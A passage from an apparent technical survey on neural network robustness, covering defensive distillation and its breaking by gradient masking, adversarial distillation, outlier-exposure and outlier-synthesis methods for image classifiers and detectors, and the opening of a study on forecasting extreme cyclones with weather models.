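Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, because they wanted resistance to adversarial examples and not a smaller network. Their procedure has four steps:

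1. Train a network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its class probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the same images, with those probabilities as labels and the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

They expected this to help partly because soft labels should keep the network from fitting ambiguous images too tightly. An ordinary label pushes the probability of every wrong class towards zero, even for a badly written 7 that looks a lot like a 1. A soft label for that image could instead give 60% to 7 and 40% to 1.

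The other reason comes from the derivative of the softmax. If x is one pixel, the probability of class i changes with it at the rate

∂pᵢ/∂x = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂x − ∂zₗ/∂x)

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes this rate smaller, so the output is less sensitive to the pixel. Papernot and colleagues expected the trained weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, although they wrote that this needed further formal analysis. The argument's weakness is that it assumes fixed logits, but training at a high temperature changes them.

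They tested nine-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack changed at most 112 of an image's input values, each by a large amount, to make the network output a chosen wrong class. They made 900 attempts per network, one for each of the nine wrong classes for each of 100 images. Distilling at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Distillation seemed to have little effect on accuracy on ordinary images, which never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

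Papernot and colleagues also measured the input gradients. On 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the distilled network's average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as a sign of a smoother network. But their software used 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent numbers that small at full precision, so a numerical problem could equally have produced the result.

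### Why the gradient vanished

Suppose the soft label for an image gives the right class 95% and one other class 5%. To match it, the student's logits for the two classes must differ by 3 after division by the temperature, since 1 / (1 + e⁻³) is about 95%. At a temperature of 100, the logits must be 300 apart before the division.

When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks that gap, and the wrong class gets a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero and the right class's probability to exactly 1. The gradient at the logits is the probabilities minus the right answer, or (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation then gives a zero gradient at every pixel, so an attack that follows the input gradient doesn't change the image.

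The failures can still be there, hidden by gradient masking. An attacker who again divides the logits by 100 gets a usable gradient of about (−0.05, 0.05). The division never changes which logit is larger, so an image that fools the network at a temperature of 100 also fools it at 1.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed the explanation on MNIST. The sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at a temperature of 100. They then modified the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, mainly by restoring the division by 100. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner concede that the comparison isn't entirely fair,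 because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

The inflated logits would also make the classifier overconfident on outliers. If a clothing classifier gives a teapot a logit gap of 3 at the training temperature, it is 95% confident at that temperature and practically certain at a temperature of 1.

### Stronger attacks and transfer

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) designed three attacks, one for each of the three common measures of how close an altered input is to the original. All three had a 100% success rate on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, even though they had to make the network choose a particular wrong class.

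That 100% comes with no limit on the size of the change, so the sizes also matter. When the target was a randomly chosen wrong class, distillation raised the average straight-line distance between the original and altered images from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is large in relative terms but tiny in absolute terms, since changing one greyscale pixel from black to white is a distance of 1. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal.

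They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the stronger attack, the correlation between temperature and the distance needed to fool the network was −0.05, practically none. So the original experiment had measured how much temperature disrupted one attack.

Finally, Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled network without using its gradients, by building adversarial digits on an undefended network and feeding them to the distilled one. Digits that only just fooled the first network often failed to fool the second, but about 100% succeeded when the wrong class's logit led by 40 on the first network. A lead of 20 was enough between two undefended networks, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but didn't prevent it.

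### The designers' reply

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported further results in the same month as the first break, but did not mention it. It tested the defense against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. Distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the attack's success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

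Carlini and Wagner made the obvious correction, dividing the logits by the temperature before applying the same one-step attack. Distillation still stopped the attack, and they wrote that they couldn't explain why. But other attacks succeeded every time on networks of the same kind, so this result does little to support the defence.

By the following year the designers had accepted the main point. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, acknowledge that attackers can evade the original defence, and they attribute this to gradient masking and to adversarial examples that transfer from undefended networks. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and gives the student an extra "outlier" class. The first network processes each training image 20 times, with different units randomly switched off each time, and the variation in its logits serves as a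 measure of uncertainty, σ. The new soft label is

- outlier class: 0.9 · σ / (largest σ in the training set)
- correct class: the rest

For example, a digit with half the largest uncertainty gets 45% for "outlier" and 55% for its correct class. The training loss also includes a penalty meant to protect against very small changes.

The defence was tested only on MNIST, where its accuracy on ordinary digits was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for the same network without the defence. Against two of three attacks, the student correctly classified or flagged a large share of the altered digits if the changes were not too big. The third attack, based on Carlini and Wagner's work, still succeeded at some settings. Digits altered using other networks were about as effective as direct attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

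Papernot and McDaniel call this evaluation preliminary. They used existing attacks and did not design one for the new labels. This is a serious gap, because all ten detectors Carlini and Wagner examined in the paper described earlier failed against tailored attacks.

### Copying a robust teacher

Defensive distillation starts from a teacher that has no robustness to pass on. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, asked what happens with a teacher that does, having gone through adversarial training (see *Training on worst-case perturbations*). Their student was MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones. They compared plain distillation on unaltered images with a method of their own, ARD, which repeats these steps for each batch:

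1. Record the teacher's softened probabilities for each original image.
2. Use PGD to find the change within the budget that most raises the student's loss on the correct label.
3. Update the student so that its probabilities for the altered image move closer to the teacher's probabilities for the original.

In symbols, with S for the student, T for the teacher, t for the temperature and δ for the change that PGD finds, the loss is

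α t² KL(Sₜ(x + δ), Tₜ(x)) + (1 − α) · cross-entropy(Sₜ(x), y)

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The factor t² makes up for the smaller gradients at a high temperature, and α sets the teacher's weight relative to the ordinary labels. Goldblum and colleagues mostly used α = 1, so the student's updates depended only on the teacher's probabilities. The table gives accuracies for the CIFAR-10 student, with robust accuracy measured against a 20-step PGD attack.

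| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Plain distillation: ordinary / robust | ARD: ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 93.5% / 0.0% | 84.2% / 44.6% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 44.5% | 76.9% / 38.2% | 79.5% / 50.2% |
| Robust WideResNet | 56.6% | 85.6% / 21.7% | 82.6% / 50.4% |

Plain distillation can pass on most of a teacher's robustness without adversarial examples, as it did for the robust ResNet-18, but it is unreliable. The more robust WideResNet produced a much less robust student, and on CIFAR-100 a teacher with 28.4% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.3%. Mixing in the ordinary labels, even at a weight of only 5%, raised the ordinary accuracy of the robust ResNet-18's student to 91.6% but cut its robust accuracy from 38.2% to 9.7%.

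ARD worked with all three teachers, including the one with no robustness, so most of the benefit must come from training on altered images, which is adversarial training. Replacing the non-robust ResNet-18 teacher with the robust one raised the student's robust accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 4.7 points. With adversarial training and no teacher, MobileNetV2 reached 80.5% ordinary and 46.9% robust accuracy. A good teacher improved on that by three or four points. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) gives a similar account of later research, in which adversarial training is the real source of robustness and distillation is an efficient way to transfer it.

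The robust student's main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered photos. With the WideResNet teacher and ARD, it classified 82.6% of them correctly, 11 points less than the non-robust student in the first row. But it has about 5% of its teacher's parameters and does 1.4% of the arithmetic for each image. Training with ARD took 41 hours on one graphics processor, the same as adversarial training, while plain distillation took 5. A faster version of ARD also took 5 hours but reached only 37.1% robust accuracy.

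Goldblum and colleagues' tests predate AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies they report may be somewhat too high. Gradient masking probably doesn't explain these accuracies, because the student distilled from the WideResNet still had 50.0% robust accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD.

### Robust teachers that produce weak students

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, found that choosing the most robust teacher available can backfire. They trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with several teachers from the RobustBench list, using RSLAD, a later relative of ARD. The robust accuracies below are measured with AutoAttack. The last column shows the drop in accuracy under PGD from the student's best epoch to its last.

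| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Drop after best epoch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.44 |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.20 |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.01 |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.15 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. The usual explanation for such a result had been that a small student can't match a very large teacher. Size doesn't explain these results, because the smallest of the four teachers, WRN-28-10 (the numbers are its depth and width), produced the least robust student.

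The two poor teachers were both highly confident, even on images altered to fool the student. When Lee and Chung made one of the good teachers more confident by mixing the true labels into its outputs, the student's predictions under attack became less stable. This is better evidence about the effect of confidence than a comparison between teachers, which differ in many other ways.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the problem to images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 robust ResNet-18 networks, ten with each of six methods, and all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. A large teacher can therefore be rightly confident about an image that its smaller student can't learn to classify robustly.

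Suppose the student gives each of two classes 50% on such an image. If the teacher gives one class 99%, the gradient at that class's logit is 0.5 − 0.99 = −0.49, so training keeps raising that logit. The student can't use the feature that the teacher relies on, so it lowers its loss by memorising accidental details of the image, which then mislead it on new images. If the teacher also gives each class 50%, the gradient is zero and training doesn't push the student to memorise those details. Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a simplified two-layer student that can't detect one of two useful features at all. Real students can probably detect such features to some extent.

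They also compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one across five distillation methods. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one class and 2.30 when it is spread evenly over ten. On the difficult images, the confident teacher's entropy averaged 0.059 and the uncertain teacher's averaged 1.882.

| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
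|---|---|---|
| Student's ordinary accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Student's robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Drop after best epoch (points) | 7.2 | 0.5 |

With the same teacher, the best and worst methods were never more than 6 points apart in robust accuracy, so the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. This suggests a check that a developer could run before distillation with fairly little compute. The developer would train one reference network adversarially, collect the training images it gets wrong at its best epoch, and run each candidate teacher on them under attack. The teacher whose predictions have the highest average entropy should be best. Across many public models, this entropy correlated strongly with the student's robust accuracy, while the teacher's own robust accuracy correlated negatively. A network that gives high-entropy predictions on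 every input would also score well, so the check only makes sense among teachers already known to be robust.

Other recent work changes the training instead of the teacher. In their earlier paper, Lee and Chung give less weight to images whose altered versions affect the student but not the teacher. They report higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than previous methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues make two altered copies of each image, one chosen to fool the student and one on which the teacher does at least as well as on the original. They report consistent gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against both direct attacks and attacks transferred from other networks. Both groups tested their own methods. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*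 (2026) applies adversarial distillation to robustness that a developer can prove (see *Proving bounds on a network's behaviour*).

### Learning from vision-language models

A network that withstands small changes to its inputs may still fail on sketches or unfamiliar objects. Large vision-language models such as CLIP are attractive teachers for these cases because they were trained on huge collections of images and text from the internet. *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) is one attempt to give small networks some of that breadth.

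*Distilling Large Vision-Language Model with Out-of-Distribution Generalizability* (2023) focuses on the lists of numbers the teacher uses to represent images, and distills with small to medium-sized datasets. It measures how closely the student matches the teacher in how it arranges images relative to one another and in how well it aligns images with text. Alignment with text matters for new classes. If the student places a photo of a glove close to the teacher's representation of the word "glove", it can name the object even though "glove" was not among its training labels. The student could then classify some outliers correctly instead of only flagging them with a low confidence score.

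The student learns to match the teacher only on the images used for distillation, so their variety probably matters a lot. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments with plain distillation suggest this, since adding flipped and cropped copies of the training images raised the student's robust accuracy from 32.1% to 38.2%. A retailer who distils CLIP only on studio photos of garments shouldn't expect the student to handle sketches as well as CLIP does.

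As with pretraining, the test images may be more familiar than they look. The teacher may have been trained on them or on very similar images, which can indirectly help the student even if the student was never trained on them. This is often impossible to rule out when the teacher was trained on internet data.

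## Training on outliers to lower false confidence

A developer can show a network outliers during training and penalise it for being confident about them. The network then trains on two sets of images at once. It learns to classify the ordinary images from their labels, as usual, and it learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes when the input is an outlier. The loss is

average loss on ordinary images + λ · average penalty for confidence on outliers

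where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The clothing retailer's outliers might be photos of gloves, teapots and umbrellas.

### Penalties for confidence

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced the best-known version, outlier exposure, in 2019. Its penalty is the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and an even guess. For K classes, an ordinary image x with label y, and an outlier u, the loss is

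−log p_y(x) − λ · (1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ(u)

averaged over both sets of images.

Suppose the clothing classifier gives a teapot 90% for "bag" and 1.1% for each of the other nine classes. The penalty is then 4.06, compared with a minimum of 2.30 when every class gets 10%. The penalty's gradient with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus 0.1, which is 0.8 for "bag" and about −0.09 for every other class. Training therefore lowers the logit for "bag" and raises the others.

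Hein and colleagues proposed two related methods alongside their theorem on confidence far from the data. Both use random noise as the outliers, so they need no second set of photos. CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) penalises the logarithm of the confidence, log maxₖ pₖ(u), which is also lowest when every class gets the same probability. On the teapot, its gradient for "bag" is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and it shrinks further as the network becomes more certain. With the same λ, outlier exposure therefore corrects extreme overconfidence much more strongly.

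ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) applies the same penalty to the worst image near each noise image:

max log maxₖ pₖ(u + δ), over all changes δ within the perturbation budget

The training program runs a PGD search on each noise image, altering it to raise the network's confidence as much as it can. It then trains the network to be less confident about the altered image.

The table gives the mean confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks from their experiments:

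| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 photos | About 76% | About 76% | About 76% |

Both methods lowered confidence on plain noise to that of an even guess. But CEDA lowered it only around the noise images it sampled, and a search still found nearby images on which the network's confidence was almost 100%. ACET had trained on the results of such searches, so its confidence stayed low. Without a proof, the true worst case for ACET may be higher than 11.2% (see *Proving bounds on a network's behaviour*).

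The last row matters most to a developer who worries about real photos. Neither method made any difference on photos of unfamiliar objects, because the benefit of training on outliers depends on what those outliers resemble, and training on noise taught the networks to recognise noise. A clothing classifier trained with ACET would probably be unsure about the output of a broken camera but as confident as ever about a glove.

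### Choosing the outliers

Real photos are the simplest outliers to train on. In Shah's test on apple leaves, outlier exposure with such photos lowered FPR95 much more on cars than on flowers. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *BootOOD* that outside collections often don't represent the outliers a network receives in use. For example, a retailer can collect photos of gloves and scarves, but not of everything customers might upload.

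Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no outlier photos at all. It works with the features that the network computes just before the logits. For each class, it fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the features of ordinary images and draws outliers from the edges of that distribution. The penalty then acts on a quantity called energy:

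energy = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. ESIEE's flower, with logits of −0.25, 0.925 and 1.25, has an energy of −1.92. Adding 1 to every logit would lower the energy to −2.92 without changing any probability, so energy retains information that softmax discards. VOS trains a small extra function to tell ordinary features from synthetic outliers by their energy, which pushes the energies of the two groups apart. In use, a high energy marks an input as a likely outlier.

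Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) argue in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* that a Gaussian is often too simple to describe a class's features. If the features form a bent or irregular cluster, points at the edge of the fitted Gaussian may overlap with ordinary images or lie where no real outlier would.

A third option is to generate outlier images. Dream-OOD and NCIS do this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. This takes far more computation than drawing points in feature space, but a person can look at a generated image and throw it out if it shows a coat, which isn't possible with a list of 128 features.

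### Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis

Karzanov and Detyniecki's own method, GCOS, also works in feature space. It tries to place outliers just outside each class, where they are neither trivially easy to reject nor impossible to tell from ordinary images. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside some ordinary images for calibration.
2. At the start of each epoch, after a warm-up period, run the network on the calibration images. For each class, score how far every image's features lie from the class mean, and record the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores.
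3. During training, keep a store of recent features and find the directions in which each class varies least. Principal component analysis ranks the directions by variance. GCOS ignores the top ones, which together account for 90% of the variance, and uses the rest.
4. Start at the class mean and move along one or more of these low-variance directions, with a random sign. Find the two points where the score reaches the 95th and 99th percentiles, and place an outlier at random between them.
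5. Penalise the network unless the outlier's energy is higher than that of an ordinary image by a set margin.

The score in steps 2 and 4 is a Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared movement in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose a class has a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.04 in another, and the two percentiles are 6 and 9.2. In the second direction, a point at distance α from the mean scores α²/0.04, so the outliers lie 0.49 to 0.61 from the mean. In the first direction, a point would have to be 4.9 to 6.1 away to get the same scores. GCOS therefore produces points that are close to the class in ordinary distance but differ from it in a direction in which its members vary little.

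For step 5, with S for the energy-based score and m for the margin, the penalty is

max(0, S(ordinary) − S(outlier) + m)

The margin is the gap between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the ordinary images' scores in the batch, so it adapts as training proceeds. The paper's printed formula for S omits the minus sign from the definition of energy. Used as printed, it would train the network to give outliers larger logits than ordinary images, the opposite of the method's purpose. Developers who implement GCOS from the paper should check the sign.

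#### Results on near outliers

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested GCOS mainly on near outliers. The table shows AUROC for the main comparison, followed by the averages they report separately for five runs of GCOS.

| Ordinary images | Outliers | No outlier training | VOS | NCIS | GCOS, main result | GCOS, five-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | The same digits in swapped colours | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.967 | 0.995 | 0.929 |
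| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 0.884 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| Undamaged manufactured objects | Damaged ones | 0.949 | 0.804 | 0.965 | 0.956 | 0.987 |
| Retinas, by stage of diabetic disease | Other eye diseases | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.753 | 0.792 | 0.766 |
| Average | | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.920 | 0.935 | 0.914 |

GCOS has the best average in the main comparison, but its five-run average is slightly below that of NCIS. The main results and five-run means differ more in FPR95. On the dogs, they are 0% and 24% respectively. On the manufactured objects, the main result is more than ten standard deviations below the five-run mean, so the two sets of runs probably used different settings. The five-run means are better than the results of training without outliers on all four datasets, which is good evidence that GCOS helps, but it is uncertain whether GCOS beats NCIS.

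GCOS also scored lower than VOS on the most common test of near outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, AUROC was 0.825 for GCOS and 0.871 for VOS. With the datasets swapped, it was 0.725 for GCOS and 0.765 for VOS.

In two of the four tests in the table, whether the classifier should have low confidence on the outliers depends on its specification, because a digit in an unfamiliar colour and a broken bottle both still have correct labels. A classifier used to find factory defects should flag the broken bottle. But if a classifier is required to read digits in any colour, a better AUROC on the coloured digits means that it has become better at assigning low confidence to inputs it should classify correctly.

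Karzanov and Detyniecki also replaced the energy threshold with a statistical test meant to guarantee a limit on false alarms. The results were mixed, and one version had an AUROC of 0.024 on the dogs. They suggest that the calibration sets were too small, which would explain the AUROCs near 0.5 that other versions got, but not one near zero. A score that low means the test separated the breeds almost perfectly but ranked them backwards, which looks more like another reversed sign.

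GCOS adds little computation when there are few classes. In the paper's benchmark on one graphics card, it took 55 milliseconds per batch for 10 classes and 5.7 seconds for 1,000.

### Mixing two classes

BootOOD, proposed by Wang and colleagues, makes outliers by blending the features of two ordinary images from different classes. It relies on neural collapse, which occurs when training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly. The features of each class gather tightly around the class mean, and the class means end up roughly the same distance from a common centre.

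A blend of two classes then lies closer to the centre than either class does. If m is the distance of each class mean from the centre, C is the number of classes and λ is now the share of the first class in the blend, the squared distance of the blend is

m² · [1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · C/(C − 1)]

With ten classes and an equal blend, this is 0.444m², so the blend is two-thirds as far from the centre as the classes. BootOOD trains an extra output layer to assign such blends to shells closer to the centre than the ordinary images. A second penalty keeps the blends from pointing in the direction of any class. The developer discards the extra layer after training and detects outliers with an existing scoring rule, such as one that flags low confidence or short feature vectors.

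The choice of rule has a large effect. Feature length gave BootOOD an AUROC of 0.924 on CIFAR-10 but 0.431 on CIFAR-100, which is worse than chance. Wang and colleagues report the best of five rules for each dataset. They write that they chose the rule using only ordinary validation images, but measuring how well a rule separates ordinary images from outliers requires outliers too. The table therefore also gives the results with plain confidence as the rule throughout.

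| Ordinary data | BootOOD, best rule | BootOOD, confidence | Best method without retraining | GCOS | VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.915 | 0.825 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.816 | 0.725 | 0.765 |

The figures for GCOS and VOS come from Karzanov and Detyniecki, who used a different network and only the other CIFAR collection as outliers. Wang and colleagues also included photos from Tiny ImageNet, so BootOOD's lead over GCOS may be partly due to differences between the tests. The fourth column, from the same study as BootOOD, is a fairer comparison. It covers four scoring rules applied to an ordinary network on each dataset. BootOOD with its best rule beats them by 0.009 and 0.015, but with plain confidence it loses on CIFAR-10. A developer should therefore try several scoring rules on the existing network before retraining it.

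BootOOD had little effect on ordinary accuracy, which went from 95.2% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beat outlier exposure on near outliers for CIFAR-100, even though outlier exposure trains on real photos. They don't claim this for CIFAR-10.

### Generating outliers with Sinkhorn transport

Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, choose outliers with a score from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Their method is called Sinkhorn Boundary Outlier Generation, or SBOG. For a point z in feature space, with d for distance and ε here for a smoothing constant (not the perturbation budget), the score is

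E(z) = −ε · log(average over training features zᵢ of exp(−d(z, zᵢ)/ε))

The score is low if many training features lie near z and high if few do. For example, with ε = 0.05 and only two training features, a point at distances of 0.05 and 0.10 from them scores 0.07, while a point at distances of 0.20 and 0.30 scores 0.23.

SBOG starts from the training images with the highest scores and shifts their features slightly at random. It keeps a shifted point only if its score passes a threshold and the point is still close enough to the text representation of the class name. It then picks the remaining point with the highest score, and Stable Diffusion turns it into an image. The classifier trains on these images as outliers.

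The check against the class name matters because a point can have a high score simply by drifting towards another class. The check raised the share of candidates whose nearest training image was in the intended class from 38% to 82%.

Sun and Liu argue that their score is better than ordinary density estimation, which is also used to find sparsely populated regions, but they note that the two scores are equivalent for squared straight-line distance. In their image experiments, they scale features to length 1 and compare them by the angle between them. The usual angle-based distance between such features is exactly half the squared straight-line distance, so the gains over density estimation in those experiments probably come from other choices, such as how much smoothing to apply and which training images to compare with.

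Sun and Liu tested the outliers more directly by simulating time series for which they knew the true boundary region. SBOG placed 63% of its outliers in that region, compared with 31% for density estimation and 23% for random sampling. However, SBOG left parts of the boundary almost empty, with only 1.2% coverage of the worst-covered part.

For classifiers, SBOG lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) to 15.3%, compared with 33.9% for NCIS and 49.0% for VOS. The outliers in these tests were photos of plants, animals, scenes and textures, most of which are far outliers. The CIFAR-100 tests also used far outliers, such as house numbers, so these results don't show how SBOG compares with GCOS or BootOOD on near outliers.

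Combining results from different papers doesn't solve this problem. Karzanov and Detyniecki also tested VOS on ImageNet-100, with the same type of network and the same four outlier collections, but they started from a network already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their average FPR95 for VOS was 28.4% instead of 49.0%, a larger difference than most of those between methods.

### Unknown objects in street scenes

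An object detector draws a box around each object in a photo and names it. Because its training labels cover only known classes, it learns to treat everything else as background. An unknown object in the road may then get no box, and so no confidence score for outlier training to lower.

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) added an "outlier" class to a detector and trained it to draw boxes around unusual objects. They asked ChatGPT for a list of things that rarely appear in streets, then used Stable Diffusion to paint them into real street photos, on empty road or in place of a known object. The resulting 10,702 photos contained 15,604 synthetic outliers, or 16% of all labelled objects.

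The image generator sometimes painted the wrong object, such as another car when it was told to replace a car with a penguin. Labelling that car as an outlier would have trained the detector to treat cars as outliers. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used a second model, Grounding DINO, to check each painted region. If it found the requested object, they tightened the box around it. If it found the old class again, they restored the original photo, and if it found nothing, they removed the box.

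They compared the result with VOS and with a detector trained only on known objects. They counted every box that this second detector drew as an outlier, whatever class it assigned. The table shows the share of real unknown objects that each detector found in three test collections, with the number of false boxes in brackets. The last column is average precision on known objects, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or draws false or badly placed boxes.

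| Training | RoadObstacle | LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly | Known objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known objects only | 25.5% (144) | 28.7% (3,932) | 60.9% (6,772) | 42.2 |
| VOS | 2.9% (17) | 17.3% (921) | 39.8% (2,359) | 42.0 |
| Painted outliers | 85.2% (471) | 64.6% (2,565) | 57.3% (1,222) | 40.6 |

Training on painted outliers more than doubled the share of unknown objects found in the first two collections, but lowered the score on known objects by 1.6 points. VOS probably did badly because it trains a detector to classify the boxes it draws, but not to draw boxes around objects it would otherwise overlook.

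False alarms remain a problem. About half of the outlier boxes on RoadObstacle were false, as were about two-thirds on LostAndFound, so a car that braked for every box would often stop for obstacles that weren't there.

Ilyas and colleagues found that the results depended more on the quality of the boxes and labels than on the number of outliers or what they depicted. This may still fit the lesson from the noise experiments, because outliers can also resemble each other in size and position. RoadObstacle shows small objects on a road seen from a car, much like the painted training photos. RoadAnomaly contains web photos from other viewpoints, some with flocks of sheep, while no training photo had more than three outliers. It is also the only collection in which the new detector found fewer objects than the one trained on known objects alone, although the new detector drew far fewer false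 boxes.

### Signs that the training has gone wrong

Painted cars are one example of a common fault, which is that the training outliers contain ordinary classes. Suppose one in ten of the retailer's ordinary photos shows a coat, and so do 5% of its supposed outliers. With outlier exposure and λ = 0.5, the loss on coats is lowest when the network gives "coat" a probability of

(0.10 + 0.5 · 0.05 / 10) / (0.10 + 0.5 · 0.05) = 82%

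Further training can't raise the network's confidence on coats, because it can't tell the two sets of coats apart. "Coat" is still the top class, so accuracy doesn't change, and a developer who checks only accuracy will miss the problem. Comparing each class's mean confidence with the baseline network's would reveal it.

Training on outliers close to ordinary classes can also lower confidence too far on valid inputs that fall between classes. BootOOD treats every blend of two classes as an outlier, but a real garment can be halfway between a coat and a dress. The developer should collect some photos of such garments and measure whether confidence on them has fallen further than the specification allows.

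Ordinary accuracy can fall too, especially if λ is large or training is unstable. Energy fine-tuning lowered accuracy slightly in Shah's test. The image classification comparisons of GCOS and SBOG with other methods report AUROC and FPR95 but not ordinary accuracy, so a developer who tries either method should measure it.

Finally, the gains may be limited to outliers like those in training. CEDA and ACET would have looked like complete successes in a test that used only noise. Testing on families of outliers kept out of training would reveal the problem. For example, if the training outliers were kitchenware and furniture, the test could use gloves and scarves.

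## Training on synthetic extremes to get right answers

Training on outliers can make a network less confident about inputs it can't handle, but people in the path of a record storm still need a forecast. A network trained only on weaker storms has to extrapolate to predict a record one. Synthetic extremes are artificial examples of stronger events, added to the training data so that the network doesn't have to extrapolate.

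Weather is the best-tested case. Researchers have decades of global data, so they can leave real extremes out of a network's training data and then check its forecasts of similar events.

### Hiding the strongest cyclones

FourCastNet is a network that takes 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and predicts their values six hours later. Each prediction becomes the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. The network learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

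In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by the sea-level pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. To remove cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5, they deleted every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed 25% of the data, so they also made a control set of the same size by deleting other samples at random.

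| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Storms intensify fairly well, but somewhat too little |
| 25% removed at random, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| No Category 3 to 5 cyclones anywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Tested Pacific storms all intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | Tested Atlantic storms all intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

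The researchers trained five networks on each dataset, starting from different random weights. They couldn't save time by fine-tuning an existing FourCastNet because it had already been trained on the cyclones they wanted to withhold. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four high-end graphics processors.

The test set was 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call these Category 5, although ERA5 understates the strength of many storms and the official scale uses wind speed. They ran each network on each storm at two stages of its growth, from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 5,100 forecasts per dataset at each stage.

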